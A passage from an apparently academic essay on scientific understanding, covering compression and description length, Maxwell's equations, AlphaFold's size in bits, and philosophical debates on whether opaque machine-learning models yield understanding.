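| 0.7 | 2,400 | 2,403 | −3 |
| 0.8 | 3,141 | 3,139 | +2 |
| 0.9 | 3,972 | 3,973 | −1 |
| 1.0 | 4,905 | 4,905 | 0 |

A whole number up to 8,191 takes 13 bits, so listing the ten readings takes 130 bits. The recipient already knows the times. We could instead send the law followed by the differences. If formulas are written in a language with 16 symbols, each symbol takes 4 bits. The formula g × t × t ÷ 2 has seven symbols, plus one to mark the end, so it takes 32 bits. Giving g to two decimal places takes another 10. The differences all lie between −4 and +3, which is eight possibilities, so they take 3 bits each.

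| Description | Formula | Fitted numbers | Readings or differences | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings alone | 0 | 0 | 130 | 130 |
| Straight line, 5.40t − 0.98 metres | 24 | 20 | 100 | 144 |
| Law of fall | 32 | 10 | 30 | 72 |

The straight line misses some readings by half a metre, and recording the corrections takes more bits than recording the readings with no theory. A polynomial with ten coefficients could pass through every reading and leave no differences to record, but the coefficients would take about 130 bits, because a different table of readings would need different ones. Overfitting here only moves bits from the differences into the hypothesis, so it doesn't shorten the total description.

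The law of fall starts to save bits at the fifth reading. Recording a hundred readings over the same second would take 342 bits with the law, compared with 1,300 without it.

### Wilkenfeld: more information from a smaller store

In *Understanding as Compression* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld turned this measure into an account of understanding. On his account, one person understands something better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. What counts as useful depends on the context, and she must also know which information is relevant.

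Wilkenfeld's main example is a fellow graduate student who had to prove in an exam that a system of logic is sound, meaning that it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. To save time, the student memorised the whole proof. If he had forgotten one step, even a trivial one, he would have been unable to continue. An experienced logician remembers the rules of the system and the general plan of the proof, and works out the rest. Both could write the same proof, but the logician has to remember much less. Similarly, someone studying electromagnetism could memorise the fields of a sphere, a wire and a coil, or learn Maxwell's equations and derive all three.

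An obvious objection is that some compression brings no understanding. If a proof contains a long run of similar symbols, a rule for that run leaves less to memorise but makes the proof no clearer. Wilkenfeld accepts the example but replies that his account concerns people, who could hardly store a proof as a pattern of symbols the way a computer can. In his view, the kinds of compression people really use tend to help them understand. He adds that surface patterns are sometimes what someone needs to grasp. An artist who wants to know why Picasso's *The Old Guitarist* provokes such a strong reaction may learn something from the rule that the next patch of paint is probably blue.

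The reply also helps with a problem for Friedman and Kitcher. The student's system of logic used a single connective, the Sheffer stroke, which means "not both" and can replace "and", "or" and "not". The philosopher Paul Humphreys pointed out in 1993 that such a system is more unified than the usual ones but harder to understand. Wilkenfeld can explain this, because most people cannot unpack the shorter system and have to memorise its results instead.

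But the reply relies heavily on usability, so one could ask why compression is still needed. Wilkenfeld considers the suggestion that understanding is just useful knowledge. He answers that someone who understands can deal with new cases, and that it would be odd to say a person who can derive one new result from a theory understands it as well as someone who can derive hundreds. Once we compare how much people can derive with how much they start from, we are measuring compression. This seems right, but it makes compression a measure of how much someone understands rather than a complete account of what understanding is.

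In a footnote, Wilkenfeld considers 22 noisy points that come from a quadratic function. He thinks a tenth-degree polynomial might be a shorter record of them than the quadratic plus 22 errors. He accepts that the polynomial would then give a better understanding of those points alone, while the quadratic gives a better understanding of their place in the wider world. He may be conceding too much, because a tenth-degree polynomial has eleven coefficients and generally can't pass through 22 points, so it needs a list of errors as well. If the noise is small, the two-part measure will usually favour the quadratic even for the original points.

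### Morales Carbonell: compressing the connections

Wilkenfeld says little about the form in which people store what they understand. In *Compressing Graphs*, Felipe Morales Carbonell (2023) proposes that they store it as a graph in the mathematical sense, a set of points with links between some of them. The points might stand for facts, causes or places, and the links for the relations between them.

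He motivates this partly with a thought experiment from the philosopher Georgi Gardiner. Two robots have the same information about a subject, but one stores it as a list of statements and the other also stores the links between them. Gardiner argues that the second robot is in a better position, and that adding statements to the first robot's list would not put it in an equally good one.

Morales Carbonell uses an example with four points and four links to show how a graph can be compressed. The derivations in Maxwell's theory happen to have the same shape if the points are Gauss's law, conservation of charge, the displacement current and light waves. Gauss's law and conservation of charge both lead to the displacement current, while light waves depend on the displacement current and on Gauss's law. We could list these four links one by one, or we could say that everything is linked to everything,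 except that conservation of charge has no direct link to Gauss's law or to light waves. The second description is a general rule with two corrections, just as the law of fall came with a list of differences. It saves little for four points but can save a lot for thousands.

The proposal's graphs represent how the parts of a theory depend on one another, which a count of bits leaves out. A defender of compact theories values Maxwell's equations partly for these dependencies, since changing one equation disrupts the others. Morales Carbonell also distinguishes compression from summary. A summary drops whatever is uninteresting for the task at hand, so nobody can fully recover the original from it. He warns that a more compressed graph can serve some tasks worse than a less compressed one, and in a note to *Compressing Graphs* he adds that introducing falsehoods can make a graph easier to compress.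 He leaves it to psychologists to find out whether people store knowledge this way.

### Maxwell's equations and Thor

If shortness matters, we need to know what language to measure it in. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Occam's Razor* (2007) compares two explanations of lightning. To a Norse villager, "Thor was angry and threw a lightning bolt" is far shorter than Maxwell's equations, which can't be stated without calculus. Yudkowsky argued that the sentence is short only because the listener already has a human brain, which supplies the meaning of "angry". A computer program that simulates Maxwell's equations would be much easier to write than one that simulates an emotional mind.

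Readers of the essay raised two objections. The first is that programs for solving Maxwell's equations are not short. General-purpose software for equations of this kind runs to about a megabyte, or eight million bits. But much of that code is for speed and convenience, and Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program, however slow. In 1966 the engineer Kane Yee published a basic method that updates the electric and magnetic fields in turn on a grid. A bare version takes a few dozen lines of code, perhaps 20,000 bits. Even a one-megabyte program would probably be much shorter than one that simulates a mind.

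The second objection is better. The villagers already know that people exist, so their description of the world includes humanlike minds, and adding one more takes few extra bits. If someone finds a vase on the floor, "a person knocked it over" is a good hypothesis, even though brains are complicated. On this view, the Thor hypothesis takes many extra bits because of his power over lightning, which is unlike anything the villagers have seen a person do.

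Another argument in Yudkowsky's essay avoids both objections. Suppose someone explains the sequence 0101010101 by saying that a witch produced it. The listener still needs to hear the whole sequence, so mentioning the witch only makes the message longer. Explaining lightning by Thor's anger has the same defect unless it helps the villagers predict when and where lightning will strike. Maxwell's equations do shorten the record, because someone who knows the charges and currents can calculate the fields.

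The example also shows that the shortest program can be very different from the shortest explanation for a particular person. Physicists have to spend years learning the language in which Maxwell's theory is short.

### Twenty equations, four, two or one

The history of Maxwell's equations is a good test of whether shortness on the page matters. Their form has changed several times in 150 years, partly because of what Arthur (2024) calls historical accidents and trends. Maxwell gave each component of each quantity its own letter. All About Circuits' *Maxwell's Equations in Present Form* lists his twenty unknowns, including α, β and γ for the components of magnetic intensity.

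Heaviside got from twenty equations to four partly by leaving some out. In *3.4.2 Maxwell's Original Equations*, aetherczar counts seven that the modern four leave out. Three are Ohm's law, which relates the current in a material to the electric field, three relate the field to the displacement of charge, and one is conservation of charge. Conservation of charge follows from the modern equations, so omitting it loses no information. The other six describe materials, and an engineer working with copper or glass still needs them.

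Relativity allows a shorter form. Physicists can arrange the three components of E and the three of B in a four-by-four table F, with one row and column for time and three for space, and combine charge and current into a single quantity J with four components. A second table, G, contains the same six numbers with the electric and magnetic ones in each other's places, apart from some signs and factors of the speed of light. Maxwell's equations are then

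∂ₐFᵃᵇ = μ₀Jᵇ and ∂ₐGᵃᵇ = 0,

where ∂ₐ is a rate of change in time or along one of the directions of space, and a repeated letter means that we add up all four cases. The first equation contains Gauss's law and the Ampère–Maxwell law. The second contains the other two.

The potentials give an alternative. With φ and A combined into a four-part quantity Aᵇ, and □ standing for (1/c²)∂²/∂t² − ∇², the theory becomes

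□Aᵇ = μ₀Jᵇ.

Sorensen pairs this with conservation of charge, ∂ₐJᵃ = 0, and the potentials must meet the condition ∂ₐAᵃ = 0, which appeared in Proca's theory. He recommends the original four equations for constant fields and wave equations for changing fields, so the shortest form is not always the most useful.

In chapter 25 of volume II of his *Lectures on Physics*, Feynman took this shortening to an absurd conclusion. Take any law, move everything to one side and square it. Newton's second law gives (F − ma)² and Gauss's law gives (∇·E − ρ/ε₀)². Do this for every law of physics and call the sum U, the "unworldliness" of a situation. Squares are never negative, so U is zero only if every law holds. The whole of physics is therefore

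U = 0.

Nobody learns any physics from this equation alone, because all the physics is in the definition of U. Measured correctly, by description length, the equation is not compact, because the definitions count toward the length. Yudkowsky similarly points out that abbreviating a sentence to a made-up word such as "Fnord" saves nothing, because the speaker first has to tell the listener what the word means.

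Counting definitions in the same way reduces the advantage of Heaviside's notation. Curl stands for three expressions, one for each direction, and Maxwell's equations use it twice. If we include the definition, we write the three expressions once instead of twice, which makes the total modestly shorter. Curl is still worth defining because physicists also use it to describe flowing water and air, so one definition serves several theories, whereas U has no other use.

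Feynman thought the four-dimensional notation was more than a trick. An equation can take this form only if it holds for all observers in steady motion relative to one another, so the notation shows a fact about electromagnetism that is hard to see in the four vector equations.

A count of bits would give similar totals for all these versions, but physicists find some much easier to use than others. As Hunt (2012) notes in *Oliver Heaviside*, physicists who write the standard vector form today are usually relying on Heaviside without realising it. Someone who thinks of understanding as compression can explain the difference in ease of use by measuring length relative to what a person already knows. The two-line form is short for a physicist who is fluent in tensors, as such tables are called, and long for a first-year student. Wilkenfeld's account allows for this, but it means that a theory's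 compactness always depends on who is using it.

### AlphaFold in bits

We can roughly estimate whether AlphaFold 2 compresses protein structures. Its 93 million weights take up about 3 billion bits at the usual 32 bits each, or about 1.5 billion if 16 bits are precise enough.

For the structures, assume that a typical protein has 300 amino acids and about 2,400 atoms heavier than hydrogen. Storing three coordinates per atom at 10 bits each would take 72,000 bits per protein. A shorter description is possible because chemistry fixes the lengths of the bonds and most of the angles between them, so the structure depends mainly on how far the chain twists at each joint. With four twist angles per amino acid at 10 bits each, a protein takes 12,000 bits.

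| Item | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold's weights | 93 million × 32 | 3.0 billion |
| Training structures as coordinates | 170,000 × 72,000 | 12 billion |
| Training structures as angles | 170,000 × 12,000 | 2.0 billion |
| 200 million structures as angles | 200 million × 12,000 | 2.4 trillion |

The last row is there because DeepMind and its partners have published AlphaFold's predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

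The weights take up less space than the training structures in the crude code but more than in the better one. The comparison also has to include corrections, because the predictions aren't exact. If AlphaFold narrows each angle down to within about 11° either way, a sixteenth of a circle, it saves 4 of the 10 bits per angle, or 4,800 bits per protein. Over the 170,000 training structures, the saving is about 0.8 billion bits, which is less than the size of the weights even at 16 bits each. At 32 bits each, the saving would match the size of the weights at around 620,000 proteins.

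The saving across 200 million proteins is nearly a trillion bits, more than 300 times the size of the weights. This assumes that the predictions are accurate. Any program compresses its own output, so the saving counts only for proteins whose real shapes match AlphaFold's predictions, and experimenters have measured very few of the 200 million. But even if only one prediction in a hundred were this accurate, the saving would be about three times the size of the weights.

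The estimate also assumes that the recipient already has the amino acid sequences, including the database of 2.2 billion that AlphaFold searches for related sequences. At an average of 200 amino acids each, the database would take nearly 2 trillion bits, which is more than the whole saving. Leaving it out seems fair because biologists collected the sequences for many other purposes, but its size shows how much AlphaFold relies on information outside its weights.

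### Why the weights may cost less than they seem to

Counting 32 bits per weight almost certainly overestimates how many bits are needed to describe the network. In 1993 Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp pointed out that a weight needs only as much precision as the fit requires. If a network works equally well with a weight anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, a rough value that takes few bits is enough. AlphaFold's weights can therefore be described in fewer bits for the same reason that they are easy to vary, in Deutsch's sense.

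Another method avoids sending the weights. If a model gives an outcome probability p, a good code can record that outcome in −log₂ p bits. An outcome given a probability of 99% takes about 0.014 bits, while one given 1% takes about 6.6. The sender transmits the first few pieces of data in full, and sender and recipient train identical networks on them. The sender then uses the network's predictions to encode the next few pieces, both sides train again on the longer list, and the process repeats until all the data has been sent. The recipient then has the data and the trained network, but was sent only the training program and the encoded data.

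Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier tried this in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), on a standard collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell someone who already had the images which digit each one showed. A plain list of the digits takes 199,000 bits. Sending a network's weights at 32 bits each would take more than 8 million bits, so by the simple two-part count the network is a much worse description than the list. The step-by-step method took about 4,100 bits in total, or 2% of the plain list.

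AlphaFold would probably do well by this measure too. Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues retrained it from scratch as OpenFold and came close to its normal accuracy with 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual training data. A sender could therefore start saving bits early and keep saving them on the remaining structures. A model with many parameters can still be a compression, so someone who defines understanding by compression can't dismiss AlphaFold for its size alone.

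### What a short description can leave out

The count leaves out the person, who on Wilkenfeld's account must have the compressed representation and be able to unpack it. He says that scientists who depend on computers can still understand a great deal, because they know what kind of result to expect, know how to use the program and remember what earlier calculations showed. But someone who only knows which button to press understands very little. This seems to describe a biologist who gives AlphaFold a sequence and knows nothing else about the protein, since the compressed information is in the network and not in the biologist's head.

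Kolmogorov complexity also ignores how long a program takes to run. In principle, quantum mechanics determines how a chain of amino acids folds in water, and its equations are short. A program that applied them to a given sequence might need far fewer bits than AlphaFold's weights. By that measure, physicists had compressed protein folding about a century ago, even though the calculation was far too long to carry out. People gain little understanding of particular cases from a law if they can't work out its consequences, which is why Wilkenfeld needs the second ingredient.

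Compression also doesn't capture causal direction. Deriving the flagpole's shadow from its height takes the same number of bits as deriving its height from the shadow. Wilkenfeld accepts that his definition doesn't mention causes, but argues that when someone wants to know the cause of an event, only causal information is useful in that context. He also thinks that people sometimes understand an event through its effects. For example, a large part of understanding the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand is knowing that it helped start the First World War. The example is convincing, but his account still leaves causal direction to the context, and compression doesn't help us find it.

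### Are simpler theories likelier to be true?

People who value short theories may believe that they are likelier to be true, or only that they are easier to understand. Description length makes it easy to confuse the two, because a short description can also be a probable one. Suppose we give every hypothesis a starting probability of 2^(−L(H)), so that each extra bit halves it. Multiplying this by the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data, p(D | H), and taking the negative logarithm gives

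−log₂[2^(−L(H)) × p(D | H)] = L(H) + L(D | H).

The hypothesis with the shortest total description is therefore also the most probable. Yudkowsky illustrates the trade-off with a coin that lands HTTHHT. The hypothesis that someone fixed the coin to give exactly this result fits 64 times better than the hypothesis that the coin is fair. But specifying the result takes six bits, which reduces the hypothesis's starting probability by a factor of 64, so there is no net gain.

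The calculation's starting probabilities already favour simple theories, so it doesn't show that such theories tend to be true. Its defenders can correctly point out that there are infinitely many hypotheses and their probabilities can't add up to more than one, so sufficiently long hypotheses must on the whole get very little. But this doesn't justify halving the probability for every extra bit, or preferring a particular short theory to a particular longer rival.

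In *Occam's Razor* (2016), the statistician Cosma Shalizi thinks that experience flatly contradicts the hope that simpler theories are more likely to be true. He prefers an idea from the philosopher Kevin Kelly, who recommends starting with the simplest theory that fits the evidence because this is an efficient way to search. Someone who starts with a straight line and adds a term only when the data rule out the simpler curve will revise the curve at most once for each term the true curve needs. Someone who starts with a more complicated curve may have to drop the extra terms and later bring them back. Kelly's method doesn't assume that the truth is simple. Shalizi admits that the theorems so far depend on somewhat unconvincing definitions of "complexity" and "faster", though he expects that this can be fixed.

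The claim that simple theories are easier to understand doesn't depend on whether nature is simple. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, but students still learn a lot from it. A biologist could agree with Shalizi that nature is often complicated, and think the best account of protein folding may well need millions of numbers. She could still want a short theory that is only roughly right, because she can remember it and work out its consequences herself.

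## The case that understanding depends on use and evidence, not on the model's form

A biologist may want a short theory because she can work out its consequences herself, but whether she can do so depends on her as well as on the theory. *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, 2003) bases its account of understanding on this ability. On this account, the same theory can give understanding to one group of scientists and not to another.

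### Seeing consequences without calculating them

De Regt and Dieks call a theory intelligible to scientists in a given context if those scientists can recognise, in qualitative terms, what typically follows from it without calculating exactly. The context includes their training, skills and background knowledge. Physicists had used similar tests informally. In his *Lectures on Physics*, Feynman reports that Paul Dirac, a founder of quantum mechanics, said he understood an equation if he could tell what its solutions would be like without solving it.

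Their example is the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as molecules that fly about and bounce off the walls of their container. The theory explains why heating a gas in a closed vessel raises its pressure. Heating makes the molecules move faster on average, so they hit the walls harder and more often. The pressure is the combined effect of these hits, so it must rise.

The exact calculation follows the same steps. Suppose a molecule of mass m moves at speed vₓ towards one wall of a cubic box with sides of length L. It bounces back at the same speed, so its momentum changes by 2mvₓ. It hits the same wall again after crossing the box twice, which takes a time of 2L/vₓ. Its average force on the wall is therefore

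2mvₓ ÷ (2L/vₓ) = mvₓ²/L.

One factor of vₓ comes from how hard the molecule hits and the other from how often. Adding up N molecules that move equally in all three directions, and dividing by the area of the wall, gives

PV = ⅓ N m⟨v²⟩,

where P is the pressure, V is the volume and ⟨v²⟩ is the average squared speed. The right-hand side also equals NkT, as the textbook chapter *Temperature, Kinetic Theory, and the Gas Laws* shows, where T is the absolute temperature and k is a constant. If someone heats a sealed vessel of air from 20 °C to 100 °C, the absolute temperature goes from 293 to 373 kelvins and the pressure rises by 27%. The molecules move about 13% faster, so they hit the walls about 13% harder and 13% more often.

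Intelligibility matters because applying a theory takes scientists a lot of work. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) explains that scientists build a model to connect the general theory with the particular phenomenon. They have to decide what to leave out, such as the size of the molecules, and neither the theory nor the data determines that choice. They therefore need a feel for how the theory behaves. Scientists understand a phenomenon once they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and doesn't contradict itself.

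The calculations can be very long. De Regt and colleagues discuss a simulation of a star that passes too close to a massive black hole and gets torn apart. Astronomers had wondered why some of these events give off visible and ultraviolet light. In the simulation, a bubble of gas forms around the disrupted star, and its surface has the right temperature to emit such light. Nobody could do the arithmetic by hand, but an astrophysicist who can picture how the bubble forms can still see why the light appears.

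### Kelvin and Huygens

Standards of intelligibility have changed a great deal, even in physics. In lectures in Baltimore in 1884, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, said that he understood a thing only if he could make a mechanical model of it, which was why he could not grasp the electromagnetic theory of light. He was one of the best mathematical physicists of the century, so the equations were not too hard for him. But he had worked with springs, fluids and spinning tops throughout his career, and he could foresee how they would behave. Later students, who learned to think in terms of fields from the start, found Maxwell's theory intelligible without a mechanical model.

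Two centuries earlier, the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens had a similar objection to Newton's theory of gravity. Newton held that every piece of matter attracts every other piece at any distance. Huygens thought a body could move another only by touching it. He proposed that fast-moving particles too fine to see push heavy objects towards the Earth, and he told the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz that Newton's principle of attraction seemed absurd. By the late eighteenth century, many physicists found attraction at a distance so natural that they modelled their theories of electricity and magnetism on it.

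Steffen Ducheyne argues in *Understanding (in) Newton's Argument for Universal Gravitation* that scientists can understand each other's theories, both qualitatively and quantitatively, even when they disagree about what counts as a proper explanation. He thinks the case of Huygens shows that de Regt and Dieks require too much for understanding. If a theory must have virtues that a scientist values before he can understand it, Huygens should not have understood Newton's theory.

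Huygens's own calculations support this. Newton and Huygens both calculated how much the Earth's rotation should flatten it at the poles. Newton's answer was one part in 230 and Huygens's was one part in 578; the modern value is about one part in 298. Their answers differed because Huygens did not accept Newton's assumption that the parts of the Earth attract one another, and Huygens knew that this was the reason.

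Ducheyne's objection is strong against de Regt's definition of intelligibility as the value that scientists attribute to the qualities that make a theory easy to use, because Huygens could use Newton's theory without valuing attraction at a distance. The objection is weaker against the test itself, which Huygens passes because he could foresee the theory's consequences. De Regt and Dieks can add that understanding a theory is different from understanding gravity. Huygens knew what followed from Newton's theory but didn't think it explained why apples fall.

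Newton thought such critics wanted too much. According to Ducheyne, in 1712 Newton compared his theory to an account of how a clock's wheels drive each other, given by someone who doesn't know why the weight falls. That person has still made good progress in understanding the clock.

### A beginner with Maxwell's equations and an expert with AlphaFold

A strong magnet dropped down a copper pipe falls surprisingly slowly, even though copper doesn't attract magnets. A physicist who knows Maxwell's theory can predict this. The falling magnet changes the magnetic field in the copper, which by Faraday's law drives a current around the pipe, and the current produces its own magnetic field. This field must slow the magnet, because a field that sped it up would create energy from nothing. The theory isn't yet intelligible to a beginner who has the same four equations but expects the magnet to fall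 as fast as it would outside the pipe.

A structural biologist who has run AlphaFold thousands of times can often say roughly what a new run will produce. A protein with few known relatives will probably get a low confidence score. A stretch of the chain that has no fixed shape in the cell will come out as a loose ribbon, also with low confidence. Replacing a single amino acid will usually leave the predicted shape almost the same, even if the mutation would ruin the real protein.

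By de Regt and Dieks's test, AlphaFold is partly intelligible to this biologist. People can get better at predicting what a network will do, just as physicists got better at thinking about fields, so opacity may be partly a matter of inexperience. But predicting what AlphaFold will do is not the same as understanding proteins. In the case of the mutation, she correctly predicts that the network will be wrong, and she also relies on biochemistry she learned elsewhere. For understanding, de Regt and Dieks require an explanation as well as an intelligible theory, and long practice with a tool doesn't provide the explanation.

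In *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*, Insa Lawler argues that recognising a theory's consequences is a sign that the theory is intelligible rather than what makes it so. This seems right, and it helps with the case of the biologist, because people can also recognise consequences out of habit. Lawler adds that de Regt's account implies that someone can gain understanding from a mere correlation. The warehouse keeper who knows only where bars rust would then understand a little about rust.

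De Regt argues in *Scientific understanding* (2015) that understanding a phenomenon consists in being able to use a theory to predict how a system will behave. The theory must be intelligible, but it need not be true. This explains how students can learn from the ideal gas law even though it is false in some respects. The account faces a problem, however, because anyone with a computer can use AlphaFold to make predictions. De Regt's best reply is that such users read the predictions off a screen and don't see for themselves why the predictions follow.

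In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), Mario Krenn and colleagues adopt de Regt and Dieks's test for research that uses AI. They think a system that always predicted correctly would be enormously useful but would still not satisfy scientists. By this test, scientists would have good reason to be dissatisfied, because they might be unable to foresee anything without asking the system.

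### Sullivan: evidence that links a model to the world

Emily Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, distinguishes understanding a model from using it to understand a phenomenon. She argues that the main obstacle to using a neural network this way is link uncertainty (a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon), not the network's complexity or opacity.

Sullivan first argues that people can use some programs without knowing much about how they work inside. For example, the factorial of 7 is 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040. One program might compute it by keeping a running product: 1, 2, 6, 24, 120, 720, 5,040. Another might treat it as 7 times the factorial of 6, and so on down to 1, before multiplying the numbers together. If a climate model needs factorials, a scientist can use it to understand the climate without knowing which method the programmer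 chose. She calls such details the implementation. To understand the climate, the scientist needs the higher-level fact that this part of the program computes factorials.

In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, two kinds of coin on a checkerboard represent people of two races, and some squares are left empty. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind, so a coin with eight neighbours stays put if at least three are like it. Although a coin can stay put while in the minority, the board usually ends up divided into separate areas. People can learn from this result without following each coin or knowing which programming language a computer version uses.

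At first, Schelling's model showed only that mild preferences could produce segregation, which philosophers call a how-possibly explanation. It did not show that these preferences had segregated real cities, because there was no evidence that people moved house for this reason. If discrimination by banks and governments had caused all the segregation, the model would have been just as easy to follow but would have explained none of it. In the early 1990s, the geographer William Clark compared the model with survey data and found limited support for it. In Sullivan's view, this evidence made the model more explanatory, although nobody had learned anything new about how it worked.

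Knowing too little about a model can still prevent understanding. People who knew only that a board of mixed colours went in and a board of clusters came out would learn nothing about preferences. Sullivan thinks neural networks are less opaque than this. Their builders choose the data and the task, know how the training works, and test the result on new cases. They can also use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. Such a map can show, for example, that a program for telling wolves from dogs is responding to snow in the background.

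Sullivan then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque:

- **Skin cancer.** Andre Esteva and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma in photographs of skin. Doctors already had extensive evidence that the appearance of a mole is related to whether it is cancerous, so link uncertainty is low. Sullivan thinks that the network can help doctors and patients understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. The training images showed mostly white skin, so this understanding does not extend to everyone.
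- **Disease prediction.** Deep Patient, a network from Mount Sinai hospital in New York, learned from the records of about 700,000 patients. Its builders tested it on 76,214 patients and 78 conditions, including schizophrenia and severe diabetes, and it improved predictive accuracy by 15%. But it did badly on diabetes without complications, possibly because doctors test for that condition at routine check-ups, so having had the test says little about who is ill. This suggests that the network partly tracks what doctors decide to do rather than what causes disease. It shows that medical records can predict many diseases and suggests causes to investigate, but it doesn't explain why a particular patient became ill.
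- **Sexual orientation.** Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski trained a network on photographs from dating websites. Given five pictures each of a gay and a straight person, it could tell which was which 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. They took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also responded to grooming and to how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones in the womb, and other research spoke against the theory. Despite its high accuracy, the network provides no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from.

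These cases make it very plausible that evidence matters and that high accuracy can't replace it. They don't show that opacity is harmless. Equally opaque models may provide different amounts of understanding because the evidence behind them differs, but all of them might provide more if they were less opaque.

Sullivan considers the worry that the outside evidence might provide all the understanding, and answers that the model remains useful once the link is secure. This is convincing for Schelling's model, because no survey of people's preferences would reveal that mild preferences can divide a city. It is harder to name a similar contribution from the melanoma network. The network may find new visual signs of cancer, but someone would have to identify these signs before doctors could learn from them.

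### Does the network itself have to be understood?

The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart accept that evidence for the link is necessary, but deny that people can ignore how the network works. They argue that the comparison with factorials fails. Anyone who knows the rule for factorials can say what the correct output is for any whole number, but no such rule exists for recognising handwritten digits. There are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and the standard collection of digits has labels for only 70,000 images. A user of the trained network therefore doesn't know what function it computes in the way that a climate scientist knows what a factorial is.

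Räz and Beisbart also doubt that saliency maps give people enough insight. A map applies to one image, and the network may respond to different features in a very similar one. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a network's weights and found that some popular methods still produced much the same map. Maps from those methods can't reveal much about what the network learned.

Both sides of the dispute discuss a network that researchers trained to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The network rated patients with asthma as low risk. Asthma patients in the records had in fact died less often, because hospitals had treated them as emergencies and given them intensive care. A doctor who relied on the network to decide whom to send home would have put these patients in danger.

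Räz and Beisbart think such cases show that people need knowledge of the network itself, specifically which features it relies on and how it combines them. Sullivan, in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, treats the asthma case as a problem with the link, because the data represented the risk to patients who receive treatment rather than the risk doctors wanted to know about. The history partly supports both views. The researchers noticed the problem when a simpler program, trained on the same records, produced a readable rule that asthma lowers the risk. They had to read a model to find the mistake, but they didn't have to inspect the network. Sullivan explicitly allows comparing an opaque model with a transparent one to check the link.

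Räz and Beisbart's objection therefore refutes the claim that knowing how a model works internally never matters. But it doesn't show that people always need this knowledge, since other evidence can sometimes rule out the same mistakes. They also concede that networks can provide a weaker kind of understanding, in which people learn how things in a field are connected without being able to explain why.

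### Shech and Tamir: ink and subway lines

Shech and Tamir (2023), in *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context*, draw a finer distinction among a model's details. The colour of the ink on a subway map doesn't affect how well the map represents the subway, but the connections between stations do. Many details of a trained network seem more like the connections than the ink. They are relevant in principle, even though people can do without knowing them in some contexts.

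Sullivan replies that relevance depends on what someone is trying to understand. A model's programming language is irrelevant to a doctor studying skin cancer but matters to an engineer studying why medical software crashes. She accepts that people must know the general task a network performs, and that it often helps to know which features matter most to its output. This is reasonable, but she doesn't offer a general way to work out how much people need to know. She says it depends on the risks and on the evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

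Shech and Tamir also distinguish a link that lacks evidence from one in which the data represent the wrong thing, as in the asthma case. Sullivan largely welcomes this distinction. The three disagree more about what networks help people understand. Shech and Tamir suggest it is the relationships between features in the data. If a blood measurement helps Deep Patient predict diabetes, people learn that the two go together in hospital records, but they shouldn't expect the network to explain why. Sullivan thinks people can learn more than this, because scientists use relationships in data to find out about diabetes itself. The network suggests a possible cause, and other studies test it.

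The practical difference is small, since both sides agree that the network doesn't establish causes without further research. They disagree about whether to give the network some of the credit when that research succeeds. Shech and Tamir also think that studying a network's inner layers can improve people's understanding of the phenomenon, so scientists have a reason to do it even if it isn't always necessary.

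### Beisbart: does the network contain an explanation?

In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart (2025) concludes that a network's prediction helps someone understand why the predicted event happened only if she has an explanation that is at least roughly correct, has good reason to accept it, and can draw inferences from it. He draws on several accounts of understanding, including de Regt's.

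Beisbart applies this to networks that Jonathan Weyn and colleagues trained to forecast the weather. Their forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading European model, although the team used almost no meteorology to build the networks. Beisbart writes such a forecast as an argument: the atmosphere is in a certain state today, and it changes in the way the network's function describes, so it will be in a certain state tomorrow. To explain tomorrow's weather, the premise about the function would have to contain something more, such as a law of nature or a description of causes. It might do so if someone could break the function down into meaningful parts, but a scientist who has only trained the network can't tell whether it does.

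Programmers build a conventional weather simulation on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, including blood and the air around a wing. Scientists know that the simulation contains a law because they put it there, but someone who trusts a network can at most believe that it contains an explanation. Beisbart compares this to trusting that Berta knows where the party is without knowing where it is yourself.

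He shows that an accurate forecast and knowledge of how to train networks are not enough for explanatory understanding. He accepts that scientists can use networks in other ways, such as inferring facts that help them construct an explanation. His argument doesn't cover networks designed to fit a particular problem, so it probably doesn't apply to AlphaFold. AlphaFold's designers built in some geometry, and biologists know why related sequences contain clues about which amino acids touch. They therefore know more about the basis of AlphaFold's predictions than Weyn's team needed to know about the atmosphere. That knowledge can help explain how the network finds a protein's shape, but not how physical forces produce that shape.

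### Jensen: the mechanism is what's missing

Sara Pernille Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that Sullivan chose the wrong comparison. Schelling began with a mechanism but had no evidence that it operated in real cities, while Deep Patient's builders began with evidence from hundreds of thousands of people and had no mechanism to explain it. Jensen concludes that the main obstacle to understanding is mechanism uncertainty, meaning that people don't know which causes produce the relationships a network has found.

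She prefers to compare networks with phenomenological models, which describe a regular pattern in observations without giving the mechanism. For example, the straight line fitted to the spring can predict its length very well, and measurements support it directly, but it doesn't explain why metal stretches in proportion to the load. *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* (Termine, Ratti and Facchini, 2024) makes a similar comparison and argues that people who build machine-learning models mostly don't need the theory of the field they are working in.

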